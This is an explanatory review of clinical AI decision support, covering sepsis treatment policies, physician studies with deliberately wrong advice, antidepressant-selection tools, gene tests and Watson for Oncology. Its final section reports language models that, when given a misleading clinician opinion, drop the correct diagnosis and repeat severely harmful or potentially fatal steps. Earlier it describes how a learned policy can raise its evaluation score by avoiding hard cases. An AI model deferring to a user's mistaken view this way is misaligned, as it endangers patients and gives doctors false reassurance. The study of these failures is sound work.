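No patient had received the AI Clinician's treatment, so its developers had to estimate how patients would have fared. They used weighted importance sampling, which counts past patients more heavily the better their actual treatment fits the new policy. In its basic form, each patient's weight is a product over all the decisions in the stay:

w = Π π_new(a | s) / π_doctors(a | s)

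Each patient's weight, w, is the probability that the new policy would choose the treatment the patient got, divided by the probability that doctors would choose it. The policy's score is the weighted average of the patients' outcomes, R, or Σ wR / Σ w.

Suppose three invented patients each need two treatment decisions, and a policy always picks one treatment per state. Anna's doctors made both of the choices the policy would have made, although doctors make them only 50% and 40% of the time, so her weight is 1 / (0.5 × 0.4) = 5. Ben's treatment also matched, but his doctors' choices were more common, so his weight is 2. Carl's second dose differed, so his weight is zero and his outcome doesn't count. Survival scores 100 and death scores −100. If Ben lives and Anna dies, the policy scores (2 × 100 − 5 × 100) / 7, or about −43. If both live, it scores 100, so Anna's outcome alone determines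 whether the score is positive or negative.

Long stays make this much worse, because a policy that agrees with doctors on 70% of decisions agrees on 13 in a row only about 1% of the time. In the sepsis records that Gottesman and colleagues used, an average of 25 of the 3,855 test patients had any weight. Those patients had unusually short stays, of 3.7 steps against 13 for the whole group. Even a policy of always doing what doctors most often do would have left only 167 patients with any weight.

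The patients who remain in the evaluation can also be healthier than those excluded. Under one version of the method, a policy of never giving fluid or vasopressors scored best because it was scored only on patients whose doctors had never needed to give either. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) points out that a policy can also improve its score by withholding treatment only from critically ill patients. Doctors seldom do that, so the deaths among those patients drop out of the score.

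Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, three of the AI Clinician's developers, helped write the 2018 warning. The group's follow-up, *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019), concluded that learning from records is most reliable for refining what doctors already do and less reliable for discovering new treatments.

Small effective samples remain a problem. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) reports an effective sample of 93.6 patients out of 44,894 for a policy on stroke drugs. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026), a learned comparison policy and a policy that chose at random each had an effective sample of one patient out of 500.

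### The AI Clinician and its critics

On 79,073 admissions from other US hospitals, the AI Clinician scored 84.5 and the doctors 56.9. By a rough calculation, the AI Clinician's score is probably too high. In those hospitals 16.4% of patients died, which corresponds to a score of about 67. The doctors scored lower than that, probably because later outcomes count for less. If the same reduction applied to the AI Clinician, a score of 84.5 would mean that almost nobody died, which adjusting fluids and vasopressors is unlikely to achieve.

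Komorowski and colleagues also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses happened to match the model's. This is not separate confirmation, because Gottesman and colleagues had drawn the same kind of graph for a random policy and a no-treatment policy, and both gave the same pattern. Sicker patients get bigger doses and die more often, so patients whose doses are far from almost any modest recommendation do badly.

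Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) tried to rebuild the model in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They described a patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for hours while their version recommended no treatment. They also argued that a policy could avoid being scored on the hardest cases by choosing different treatments from the doctors. They noted that in the original paper's graph, a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors.

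In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski and colleagues replied that Jeter's team had used different patients and a different model, and had picked a single case. They argued that the AI Clinician could not simply be favouring untreated patients, because it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. They had also limited it to treatments that doctors used fairly often, and wrote that it was "nowhere near ready" to direct patients' doses.

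They were right that one patient from a rebuilt model proves little. The objection to the scoring is harder to dismiss. They accept in their reply that little can be inferred where the policy and the doctors differ, but those are the only cases where the advice could change treatment. Patients in the test hospitals were on vasopressors 17% of the time, and the AI Clinician would have raised that to 30%. In 237 of its 750 patient states, no more than 5% of past decisions matched its recommendation. A later team retrained the model on newer records and got a similar score, according to *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), but they used the same scoring method, so their result has the same weaknesses.

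### A newer model and its complex cases

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested a simpler kind of policy. Their software finds the 100 most similar past cases, matched for severity, and sorts them by the treatment given over the next four hours. The twelve possible plans combine four choices about fluid (none, up to a litre, more than a litre, or diuretics) with three about vasopressors (none, one or several). The software recommends the plan with the lowest death rate. A hundred cases across twelve plans average about eight per plan, so one or two deaths can change the ranking.

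The researchers scored the model on 6,928 patients it had not learned from. The score rose by 15 points if a patient left hospital alive and fell by 15 if the patient died, with small adjustments for earlier changes in organ function. The researchers then repeated the comparison in four overlapping groups of difficult cases.

| Patients | Number | Model's score minus clinicians' (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
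| All | 6,928 | +2.97 (1.22 to 4.61) |
| Widely differing plausible plans | 2,767 | −1.43 (−4.21 to 1.83) |
| Abnormal results in at least five body systems or test groups | 1,465 | −2.98 (−6.24 to 1.38) |
| Many plausible plans | 1,104 | −1.70 (−4.97 to 3.72) |
| Severe organ failure | 1,819 | +2.37 (−1.28 to 5.37) |

The model scored better than the clinicians overall but worse in three of the four groups. None of the three deficits is statistically significant by itself, but in the first two groups the model did significantly worse relative to clinicians than it did among the other patients. Severe illness alone made little difference, so conflicting signs seem to explain the model's worse performance.

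The overall gain deserves the same suspicion as the AI Clinician's. If the 2.97-point gain on a 30-point scale came entirely from fewer deaths, it would mean roughly ten fewer deaths per hundred patients. That is hard to believe of a model that matched the clinicians' vasopressor choice 90.5% of the time and their fluid choice 67.6% of the time. The researchers capped the most extreme weights but did not report an effective sample size. The weak results in complex cases are uncertain too, because they come from the same method. Still, they led the team to ask what doctors do with advice that is often poor.

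### How 228 physicians used the advice

The researchers wrote up six complex cases from real records. In one, a 63-year-old woman with a kidney infection has a blood pressure of 71/53 after a litre of fluid, but she also has faint crackles in her lungs, so more fluid might be risky. Five experienced intensive care doctors, who did not see the software's output, rated 14 to 16 possible plans for each case from 1 (most likely to harm) to 7 (most likely to help). The one to four top-rated plans for each case counted as optimal.

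Then 228 US critical care physicians each chose plans for four to six cases. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three advice formats: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Each physician also got one case without advice.

| What the physician saw | Chose an optimal plan | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
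| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

No format differed significantly from having no advice. The recommended treatment came closest (p = 0.077), so it may have helped a little. The only formats that differed significantly from each other were the recommended treatment and the options to avoid (p = 0.002). In the preplanned analysis, which used the full ratings, that difference was barely significant (p = 0.049). The recommended treatment did beat no advice (p = 0.008) in a further analysis that counted "good enough" plans and adjusted for the quality of the advice. But in practice, patients would be affected by the advice as given, whatever its quality.

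Physicians did far better than the recommendation they were reading (56.3% against 31.8%). Ignoring it does not fully explain this, because they did at least as well as physicians who had no advice. Sivaraman and colleagues plotted the chosen plans on a grid, with fluid on one axis and vasopressors on the other. A neighbouring plan matched the recommendation on one drug and differed by one step on the other. When the advice was good, physicians who saw it chose neighbouring plans less often than unaided physicians did (21.3% against 48.7%). When it was poor, they chose them more often (38.8% against 25.5%), although that difference was not significant by itself. They often kept the fluid advice and changed the vasopressor.

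For the woman with the kidney infection, the share of physicians who planned to start a vasopressor only if fluid failed rose by 24 percentage points with the recommendation on screen. The software could not have suggested that plan because its grid had no conditional options. Some physicians wrote that disagreeing with the software had made them think again about the patient.

Physicians here often replaced a poor plan with a related one, which complicates the earlier arithmetic, where a reviewer either catches an error or lets it through. Whether such a change helps depends on how wrong the advice was. When the advice was poor, neighbouring plans were far more likely to be optimal than plans further away (odds ratio 48), which suggests that the best plan in these cases was usually one step from the software's. Moving towards badly wrong advice could do harm, and six cases are too few to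 show how often that would happen.

Physicians also over-relied on the software. When it gave a single recommendation, they chose the recommended plan in 26.8% of cases, compared with 8.0% without advice, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. When it listed options to consider, they chose poor plans from the list 17.8% of the time, up from 1.8%. When it wrongly warned against a good plan, the share choosing that plan fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

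Several physicians found the lists confusing, especially when the software suggested opposite plans with similar confidence, and 23 said that being told what to avoid helped less than being told what to do. The research team had expected less prescriptive advice to protect physicians' judgment, but a single suggestion may leave more attention for the patient.

### Unsafe advice in a simulated ward

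*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 38 intensive care physicians in a simulated bedside setting, which written cases lack. The room had a mannequin, a working monitor, paper charts and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician assessed six patients and prescribed doses before and after seeing a recommendation on a screen. The researchers had invented all the recommendations, making four safe and two unsafe, with extreme over- or underdosing. The physicians then said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

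Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe doses. The abstract's figure of 92% also counts physicians who did not stop the dose but asked for a senior colleague's opinion. Asking protects the patient only if someone senior is free in time, and physicians had asked for help in 40% of cases before seeing any recommendation. Junior doctors asked more often than senior ones (70% against 28%).

The doctors also stopped 29% of the safe doses. If 5% of 1,000 recommendations were unsafe and these rates held, doctors would stop about 40 unsafe doses, let eight or nine through, and stop about 275 safe ones. Stopping a safe dose usually does little harm when a doctor is there to set another, but it would do more harm if nobody restarted the drug.

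In one unsafe case per physician, the nurse tried three times to change the physician's mind. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, gave in and accepted a dose they had meant to stop.

Nineteen of the physicians had usable recordings from eye-tracking glasses. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports that these physicians looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, with 962 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) against 704 when it was safe. They did not look clearly more at the explanations beside it (94 fixations against 75), though the study was too small to rule out a difference. They also did not return to the charts or the patient more often. Their ratings of how useful an explanation was were unrelated to how much they looked at it.

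This fits the antibiotic study in which clinicians seldom opened the explanations. But the explanations in this experiment were identical for the safe and unsafe versions of each case, so reading them could hardly have revealed the error. The experiment shows that doctors can reject absurd doses without help from explanations, but not whether a good explanation would help them catch a subtler mistake. Their success in rejecting poor advice may not carry over to other drugs, since in an experiment on antidepressants, clinicians followed deliberately poor recommendations even when given explanations.

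### What a night shift adds

All these physicians dealt with one patient at a time, and no real patient got the treatment they chose. The simulation had no time pressure, whereas a doctor working at night may have several unstable patients, a ringing phone and a senior colleague who is at home. The physicians in the vignette study were also unusually well prepared, since 92% had at least five years' intensive care experience and most worked in academic hospitals.

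The physicians also had much more reason to expect errors than they would on a real ward, because a third of the simulated recommendations were dangerous and they knew that nobody had tested the software prospectively. In practice, a doctor might see weeks of sensible advice before a bad dose appears, and none of these experiments measured whether the doctor would still be checking by then. Errors in practice would also often be smaller than the extreme ones in the simulation, and so harder to spot.

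Vignettes also show the patient at a single moment, whereas in practice a doctor can give half a litre of fluid, return in twenty minutes and change the plan. Festor and colleagues note that doctors usually set a blood-pressure target and leave the nurse to adjust the vasopressor to reach it. These adjustments could correct a poor dose long before the next four-hourly recommendation. They could also hide the error if the nurse keeps the pressure on target while the patient gets too much fluid.

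A panel's ratings are also no substitute for data on survival. The experts had to discuss 28 of the 88 plans because their first ratings were too far apart. A randomised trial could count deaths. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes a trial in which hospitals switch, in random order, between a lower and a higher threshold for adding a second vasopressor, with deaths within 28 days as the main outcome. It compares two guidelines and involves no AI, but hospitals could alternate between a model's advice and usual care in the same way.

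## Antidepressants

Antidepressants may have no evident effect for 4 to 12 weeks, according to *AI-assisted prediction of differential response to antidepressant classes using electronic health records*. Guidelines generally recommend giving a drug 6 to 8 weeks before changing or stopping it (Ostinelli, Jaquiery and colleagues, 2025, *Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression*). A patient whose first two drugs fail can therefore lose three or four months before starting a third.

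Antidepressants often fail. When clinicians choose them by the usual trial and error, 42% to 53% of patients respond, which usually means their symptoms at least halve (*Machine Learning for Comparative Antidepressant Selection in Major Depressive Disorder*, a 2026 review). Only about 40% reach remission, meaning few or no symptoms, on their first drug (*The evolving landscape of pharmacogenomics*, 2026). About a third still have not reached remission after trying up to four drugs, according to research cited in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021).

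Doctors judge whether an antidepressant is working from the patient's account and from questionnaires such as the PHQ-9, which scores depression from 0 to 27, because no blood test shows this early on. Side effects often come before any benefit, so a patient who feels sick and no happier after two weeks may still be on the right drug. Many patients stop taking an antidepressant before they can tell whether it works.

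With delays this long, the time a clinician spends on review hardly matters. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of patients get a drug that fails when another would have worked, and that each wrong choice delays effective treatment by six weeks. By the earlier formula, a review that takes a whole day still saves time on average if it catches more than 8% of the wrong choices. But even 8% may be hard to reach. A clinician can spot a dangerous interaction, but usually can't tell that a patient about to start sertraline would do better on escitalopram. Nobody knows what percentage of patients really get the wrong drug, but it must be lower than the percentage who don't respond, because some of those patients would not have responded to any drug.

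### Clinicians given wrong advice

Jacobs and colleagues tested what happens when software recommends a poor antidepressant. They gave 220 US prescribers, 89% of them psychiatrists, 17 short patient descriptions each. Five descriptions had no advice, and twelve included a recommendation presented as the output of a machine-learning model. The researchers had made up these recommendations, eight correct and four wrong. One wrong recommendation was venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure. According to guidelines, the drug is less suitable for such patients.

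Five experienced specialists had rated 24 antidepressants as a best (1), fair (0.5) or worst (0) choice for each patient. When a participant picked a drug, their score was the rating the specialists had given it most often.

| Advice | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.357 |
| Correct | 0.384 |
| Wrong | 0.299 |

Wrong advice lowered the score significantly, while the gain from correct advice could have been due to chance. Participants averaged 0.356 over all twelve cases with advice, almost the same as without it. If we take the averages at face value, a wrong recommendation lowered the score about twice as much as a correct one raised it, so the software would have had to be right about 68% of the time to avoid lowering the average score. Participants were about as confident after wrong advice as after none, so asking them how sure they felt would not have revealed the errors.

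The recommendations came with either no explanation or one of three kinds: an empty statement that the advice was based on diagnosis codes, four facts from the patient's history, or prescribing rules of thumb such as favouring sedating drugs for insomnia. When the advice was correct, the explanation made no detectable difference. When it was wrong, participants scored lowest if they were shown the four facts (0.262), the only score significantly below the score without advice. Jacobs and colleagues suggest that simple explanations may encourage over-reliance. That is plausible, but participants given wrong advice with no explanation scored 0.298, and the two confidence intervals overlap widely. A firmer finding is that none of the explanations clearly protected participants from wrong advice.

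The score measures agreement with five specialists, all from the north-eastern US, not whether patients would recover. The answers may also be unreliable. Participants who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, close to the roughly 4% expected from picking at random among 24 drugs. Those with no familiarity chose it 34% of the time. The researchers recruited through social media over two days and paid with a $20 gift card, so some participants may have answered without much thought.

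Later work is somewhat more encouraging about clinicians. In the sepsis experiment, physicians often modified poor advice instead of copying it, and did no worse overall than physicians without advice. In depression, researchers have since moved to trials with real patients, where they can no longer set the software's accuracy.

### Accurate in one trial, near chance in the next

*Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2024) examined how well such accuracy carries over to new patients. It used five randomised trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia, with four-week results for 1,513 patients. The trials shared a symptom scale and collected similar data, which should have made the task easier. An algorithm used 217 variables, including symptoms, psychiatric history, blood tests and assigned treatment, to predict which patients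 would meet remission criteria at four weeks.

The researchers measured balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2

Sensitivity is the share of patients with remission whom the model correctly predicts will reach it, and specificity is the share of the other patients whom it correctly predicts will not. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two. Since 34% of patients reached remission, a model that predicted failure for everyone would be right 66% of the time. Its sensitivity would be 0% and its specificity 100%, so its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

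| Patients used to test the model | Average balanced accuracy | Tests better than chance |
|---|---|---|
| The same patients used to build it | 72% | 5 of 5 |
| Others from the same trial | 60% | 3 of 5 |
| Patients in a different trial | 54% | 3 of 20 |
| A fifth trial, after building on the other four | 54% | 2 of 5 |

The pattern was the same with a second type of algorithm and with other definitions of success. Chekroud and colleagues offer possible reasons. The trials enrolled different kinds of patients, from teenagers to older adults, and the data lacked social circumstances that may affect recovery. A model built on one trial also cannot estimate the effect of factors that are the same for everyone in that trial, such as how it recruits patients.

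Developers often test a model on patients held back from the same dataset, as in the second row of the table, but the third row applies to a clinic that installs the model elsewhere. The clinic should therefore ask for results from patients in other places, and then check the predictions against its own patients' outcomes. Chekroud and colleagues suggest an easier option: build a model in one health system and test it on that system's later patients. A good result would support using the model only in that system. The study does not prove that models for antidepressants will fail in the same way. Even a model that passed these tests would still need evidence that it can compare drugs and not only predict remission.

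### PETRUSHKA

PETRUSHKA, a web tool developed at the University of Oxford, combines predictions with the patient's own preferences. Ostinelli and colleagues describe how it estimates depression scores after eight weeks:

predicted score on drug X = predicted score on fluoxetine + difference between X and fluoxetine

The first term comes from the records of 187,757 English patients who took fluoxetine. The second comes from 130 randomised trials with about 40,000 participants, and it varies with age, sex and symptoms. The first term cancels when the tool compares two drugs, so its ranking of drugs by effectiveness depends on the randomised trials and largely avoids confounding by indication.

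To estimate side effects and the chance of stopping treatment, the tool applies a fixed odds ratio for each drug to the patient's starting risk. The drugs' ranking for a side effect such as nausea is therefore the same for every patient, and only the differences in risk between drugs change. Much of the personalisation probably comes from what patients want to avoid.

A drug's overall value is the average of its scores for effectiveness, the chance of stopping and side effects. The patient's answers determine how much each side effect counts toward the side-effect score. For example, two invented drugs, A and B, both score 0.6 for effectiveness and for the chance of stopping, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 1 is best. A scores 0.2 for avoiding weight gain and 0.9 for avoiding sexual problems, while B scores 0.8 and 0.4. For a patient who cares only about weight gain, A's overall value is (0.6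 + 0.6 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.47 and B's is 0.67. For a patient who cares only about sexual problems, A's is 0.70 and B's is 0.53.

The clinician can first exclude drugs that are unsuitable because of the patient's history or other medicines. The tool then shows a shortlist of three, and the patient and clinician choose together. It takes three minutes, according to the University of Oxford's *Digital tool that personalises antidepressant treatment significantly improves outcomes* (2026).

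*A Decision-Support System to Personalize Antidepressant Treatment in Major Depressive Disorder* (Cipriani, Barros Parron Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of PETRUSHKA, a tool that helps clinicians choose an antidepressant for each patient. The trial randomly assigned 540 adults in Brazil, Canada and the UK to the tool or usual care. By eight weeks, 17% of the PETRUSHKA group had stopped taking the prescribed drug, compared with 27% of the usual-care group (relative risk 0.62, confidence interval 0.44 to 0.88). Clinicians would need to use the tool with about ten patients to prevent one from stopping. Fewer patients in the PETRUSHKA group stopped because of side effects (9% compared with 16%).

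This is a useful result, but the main outcome is weak evidence of whether the drug worked, because it counted a patient who stayed on a useless drug for eight weeks as a success, but not one who sensibly switched at week six. Symptoms did not differ between the groups at eight weeks, according to Psychiatric Times' *Antidepressant Treatment Personalized by Preference, Not Pharmacogenomics* (2026). At 24 weeks, the PETRUSHKA group scored about two points lower on the PHQ-9, but only 129 people in each group, roughly half of those who started, had a score by then. Patients also knew whether they had used the tool, which may have affected their persistence and their answers. Cipriani and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They rejected a double-blind trial because a sham tool would have recommended drugs at random, according to Gratzer (2026), a psychiatrist who writes a newsletter on new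 research.

The trial also can't show whether the benefit came from personalisation or from a general change of drugs. The tool most often chose mirtazapine, escitalopram and vortioxetine, while usual care favoured sertraline, citalopram and fluoxetine. Cipriani says in the NIHR Oxford Health Biomedical Research Centre's *AI to help personalise treatment for depression in Oxfordshire* that British GPs choose one of four antidepressants nine times out of ten. If some drugs suit most people better than those four, making one of them the default might bring much of the benefit without any software. Shroff (2026), in *Long-Term Antidepressant Study Finds Differences in Sustained Treatment Response*, reports higher sustained response on escitalopram, duloxetine and agomelatine than on fluoxetine. A comparison group that all started on one well-chosen drug would help to show how much personalisation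 adds.

The trial included too few psychiatrists' patients to show whether the tool helps psychiatrists. Commentators have suggested that psychiatrists would gain less from it than GPs, because the trial found no significant difference among psychiatrists' patients. But subtracting the primary care figures from the totals leaves only 33 of these patients. Of the 15 treated with the tool, 5 stopped, compared with 3 of the 18 treated without it.

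### A trial of predicted remission

*Artificial Intelligence in Depression–Medication Enhancement (AID-ME)* (Benrimoh, Whitmore and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of software that displays each patient's chance of remission on eight antidepressants and two combinations. Separate rules in the software, based on a Canadian guideline, suggest what to do at each visit. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians, not patients. Clinicians in the comparison group received guideline training and their patients' questionnaire results. Clinicians in both groups could prescribe whatever they chose.

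Twelve of 42 patients in the software group reached remission, compared with none of 19 in the comparison group (p = 0.01). The researchers had expected about 10% of the comparison group to reach remission. If two of the 19 had, the p-value would have been about 0.19. The trial stopped early for lack of money, and clinicians with the software recruited far more patients than those without it. Many of the researchers worked for or held shares in Aifred Health, the company that developed the software. The result justifies a larger independent trial, but it is weak evidence that the software works.

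The evidence for the AI predictions is weaker still. About two-thirds of clinicians opened them at the first visit and 7% at the second, after which clinicians were not expected to need them. The model could not revise its advice after a drug had failed, and it tended to favour escitalopram. By contrast, 80% of clinicians consulted the guideline rules at the second visit and 74% at the third. If patients did benefit, prompts to act on poor progress may have helped more than the first choice of drug.

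### Gene tests

Gene-guided prescribing aims to predict how quickly a patient will break down a drug. Variants of the genes CYP2D6 and CYP2C19 affect the blood levels of several antidepressants. Patients who break down one of these drugs slowly may get side effects at an ordinary dose, and those who break it down quickly may get too little benefit.

The evidence for these links between genes and drugs is good, but it applies to particular drugs. *Pharmaco-multiomics in major depressive disorder*, a 2026 review, warns that one valid link does not show that commercial tests, which combine many genes into a ranking, are useful. In GUIDED, an earlier trial of such a test with 1,167 patients, the main measure of symptoms did not differ significantly between the groups, although some secondary results favoured the test (*Psychiatric pharmacogenomics*, 2026).

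Recent trials are also mixed. Blake, Hines and colleagues (2026) ran ADOPT PGx, which enrolled 1,460 adults and children (GMKB, *ADOPT PGx Depression Manuscript Published*, 2026). According to Vanderbilt University Medical Center, the trial used public guidance instead of a company's private algorithm, which had drawn criticism in earlier studies. Genetic testing did not improve symptoms at three months, but more patients in the gene-guided group had reached remission by six months (Hedrih, *A large trial of genotype-guided antidepressant prescribing finds no early benefit*, 2026).

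Other trials found no advantage in gene-guided prescribing. In PRESIDE, it did no better than ordinary guidelines in primary care, according to Redacción Médica's *Test genéticos para recetar antidepresivos* (2026). In *Clinicians’ experience on the effectiveness of pharmacotherapy in patients with first-episode depression*, a 2025 trial that randomised 202 patients, depression scores did not differ between groups at any point over 32 weeks. Hain, Del Tredici and colleagues (2025) report a lasting benefit in *Persistent benefit of pharmacogenomic testing on initial remission and response rates*, but their study is a further analysis of an existing trial, and several of them work for Myriad Genetics, which sells such tests.

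In both ADOPT PGx and PETRUSHKA, symptoms did not differ between the groups at two or three months, but depression had improved more in the intervention groups by about six months. Perhaps patients who avoid a badly tolerated drug stay in treatment and improve later. The late differences could also be due to chance or, in PETRUSHKA, to which patients were still answering questionnaires. For now, gene tests seem most useful for avoiding particular drugs or doses, and the case for using them to pick the best antidepressant is weak.

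### Oversight when feedback takes weeks

Clinicians can seldom tell that an antidepressant is wrong for a patient on the day they prescribe it, so most of the useful oversight has to come later. Moving the follow-up appointment from twelve weeks to six halves the delay caused by a wrong drug. Software that chooses drugs would cost more, and to save as much time it would have to halve the share of patients who get the wrong one. No large trial has shown a reduction close to that.

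AID-ME offers a workable timetable, with visits at the start, at two weeks, between four and six weeks, and at eight and twelve weeks. Patients also completed 70% of their weekly PHQ-9 questionnaires. The two-week visit is too early to judge benefit, but the clinician can ask about side effects, missed doses and suicidal thoughts. Software could send reminders and flag scores that aren't falling. It should also flag missing scores, because a patient who has stopped answering may have stopped the drug or become more ill.

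Patient and clinician should agree at the outset on a date for deciding whether to switch drugs, normally six to eight weeks away. Without a set date, it is easy to keep putting the decision off. They should make a decision on that date, but switching should not be automatic, because some patients respond late and would be taken off a drug that was about to work. A patient who has partly improved might stay on the drug or take a higher dose.

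Clinicians can also use the decision date to question the diagnosis, because software that ranks antidepressants does not check it and a better ranking would not correct it. *Choosing an Antidepressant* (Marques and Singh, 2026) advises clinicians to rule out bipolar disorder and to look for contributors such as thyroid disease, anaemia and sleep apnoea. In AID-ME, screening excluded 7 of 89 patients because they had bipolar disorder, although clinicians had put them forward as having depression.

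Patients have information that the clinician and the model lack, such as whether they would rather risk weight gain or poor sleep, and they notice side effects first. Asking about preferences takes minutes, so it can't delay treatment much. But the questions have to cover what matters to the patient, and Ostinelli and colleagues concede that PETRUSHKA leaves out emotional blunting, a dulling of feelings that some people on antidepressants find hard to bear.

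It is hard to say who is responsible for a poor recommendation. In both PETRUSHKA and AID-ME, the clinician made the final choice with the patient. But when a drug fails, the clinician and patient cannot tell whether the software was wrong, because about half of first choices fail anyway. Errors become visible only across many patients. If software predicted a 40% chance of remission for everyone and the true rate was 30%, a clinic would need the results of about 180 patients to detect the difference reliably. A GP might take years to see that many, so whoever runs the software would have to collect outcomes from many practices and check them.

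## Language models consulted about treatment

Tools such as PETRUSHKA cover a single illness, whereas a language model will answer almost any question about treating any disease, within seconds. IBM sold cancer doctors a product with a similar promise a decade ago, and that product's history explains some of the caution about today's models.

### Watson for Oncology

Watson for Oncology took a cancer patient's details and returned a list of treatments, with recommendations in green, alternatives in orange and treatments to avoid in red. According to Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, reporters from STAT, a medical news site, found that a couple of dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York told the software what to recommend. It searched the medical literature only for articles to show beside the recommendation,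 although IBM marketed it as able to find new approaches in huge amounts of medical data.

Watson's training reflected those doctors' preferences rather than patient survival, and some of the preferences had little evidence behind them. In one session, the doctors had to colour-code the options for people whose bladder cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. Updates were also slow, and the hospital's lead trainer admitted that keeping Watson current was a struggle. Guidelines for metastatic lung cancer, for example, changed within a week of one conference presentation. A doctor who relied on an outdated recommendation could delay effective treatment even when the software worked as designed.

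According to KFF Health News' *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients*, internal IBM documents that STAT obtained in 2018 showed that IBM's specialists and customers had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". The documents attributed the errors mostly to training on a small number of invented cases. Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that the errors arose in system testing, not in advice about real patients (Advisory Board, 2018), and Fortune (2018) reported that no patients were harmed. Even if both are right, IBM was selling Watson while its own specialists were finding these errors.

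Most of the research on Watson measured how often it agreed with local doctors. They agreed about 33% of the time at a Danish hospital, which decided not to buy the system. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* lists many agreement rates, including 96.4% for lung cancer in India. In a Chinese study, the main reason for disagreement was money. Watson reproduced the habits of one New York hospital, so a high rate mainly meant that other doctors had similar habits and could afford similar drugs.

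*A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine of these studies, with 2,463 patients. It counted a match with one of Watson's alternatives as agreement, which makes a high agreement rate easier to reach. As with the diabetes model, agreement could not show whether Watson or the clinicians made better choices. The same limitation applies to the figures that companies in Utah now quote for software that issues prescriptions.

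### What doctors ask now

In a survey early in 2026, 81% of US physicians said they used AI in their practice, compared with 38% in 2023 (American Medical Association, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*). The most common tasks were summarising research and writing clinical notes, according to AuntMinnie's *Physicians mixed on patient use of AI to interpret radiology results*, so much of this use has little to do with choosing drugs.

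Figures on treatment questions are rougher and come mainly from companies. Market research by EMARKETER lists comparing drugs of the same class and getting real-time treatment guidance among physicians' main uses of AI (*ChatGPT tops physicians’ AI tools, raising pharma visibility stakes*). OpenEvidence, which makes a chatbot for doctors, says that more than half of US physicians use it regularly and that they asked it 30 million questions in one month (The New York Times, *Have a Thorny Medical Question?*, 2026). EMARKETER found a lower share for OpenEvidence, 36%, and 83% for ChatGPT. In a survey by Wolters Kluwer, which sells a competing product, 38% of doctors used AI several times a day, up from 10% a year earlier (*Clinical AI tool adoption is rapidly growing*). None of these figures measures how often an answer changes a prescription.

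### How a doctor's own view changes the answer

A doctor who consults a chatbot may describe the patient and then add what they think is wrong. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested how adding this opinion affects the model's answer. The study used 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 21 versions of eight models, some of which reasoned at length before answering.

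The researchers first gave each model a case without a clinician's opinion, and the model listed possible diagnoses and next steps. They then gave it the same case with a clinician's opinion, either expert or misleading, and told it to do its own analysis. The expert opinion included the correct diagnosis and sensible next steps. The misleading one left out the correct diagnosis and proposed steps that an inexperienced clinician might suggest, some of them dangerous. The researchers ran each test 20 times.

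After the expert opinion, the models listed the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average. Some of that gain must be copying, because the answer was in the text they had just read. After the misleading opinion, they listed it 5.4 points less often. The effect varied widely between models.

| Model, after the misleading opinion | Change in how often it listed the correct diagnosis | Severely harmful steps repeated | Potentially fatal steps repeated |
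|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −29.8 points | 90.2% | 77.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −17.2 points | 82.0% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | −1.7 to −4.4 points (range for GPT-5 at higher reasoning settings) | 37.7% | 25.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | +0.2 points | 31.1% | 11.1% |

The last two columns include every step the model repeated in at least one of the 20 runs, so they overstate the risk in a single consultation. But GPT-4o repeated 29.6% of the potentially fatal steps in more than half of its runs.

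A second opinion is useful because two people who judge a case separately rarely make the same mistake. In an invented example, a doctor's plan is right for 80 patients in 100. A model that has not seen the doctor's reasoning agrees with 72 of the 80 right plans and 4 of the 20 wrong ones, so when it agrees, the plan is right 95% of the time. A model that has read the doctor's reasoning agrees with 78 of the right plans and 14 of the wrong ones, so its agreement raises the chance that the plan is right only from 80% to 85%. The doctor could then feel reassured by what is largely their own opinion, and may not notice because the model presents the result as its own analysis.

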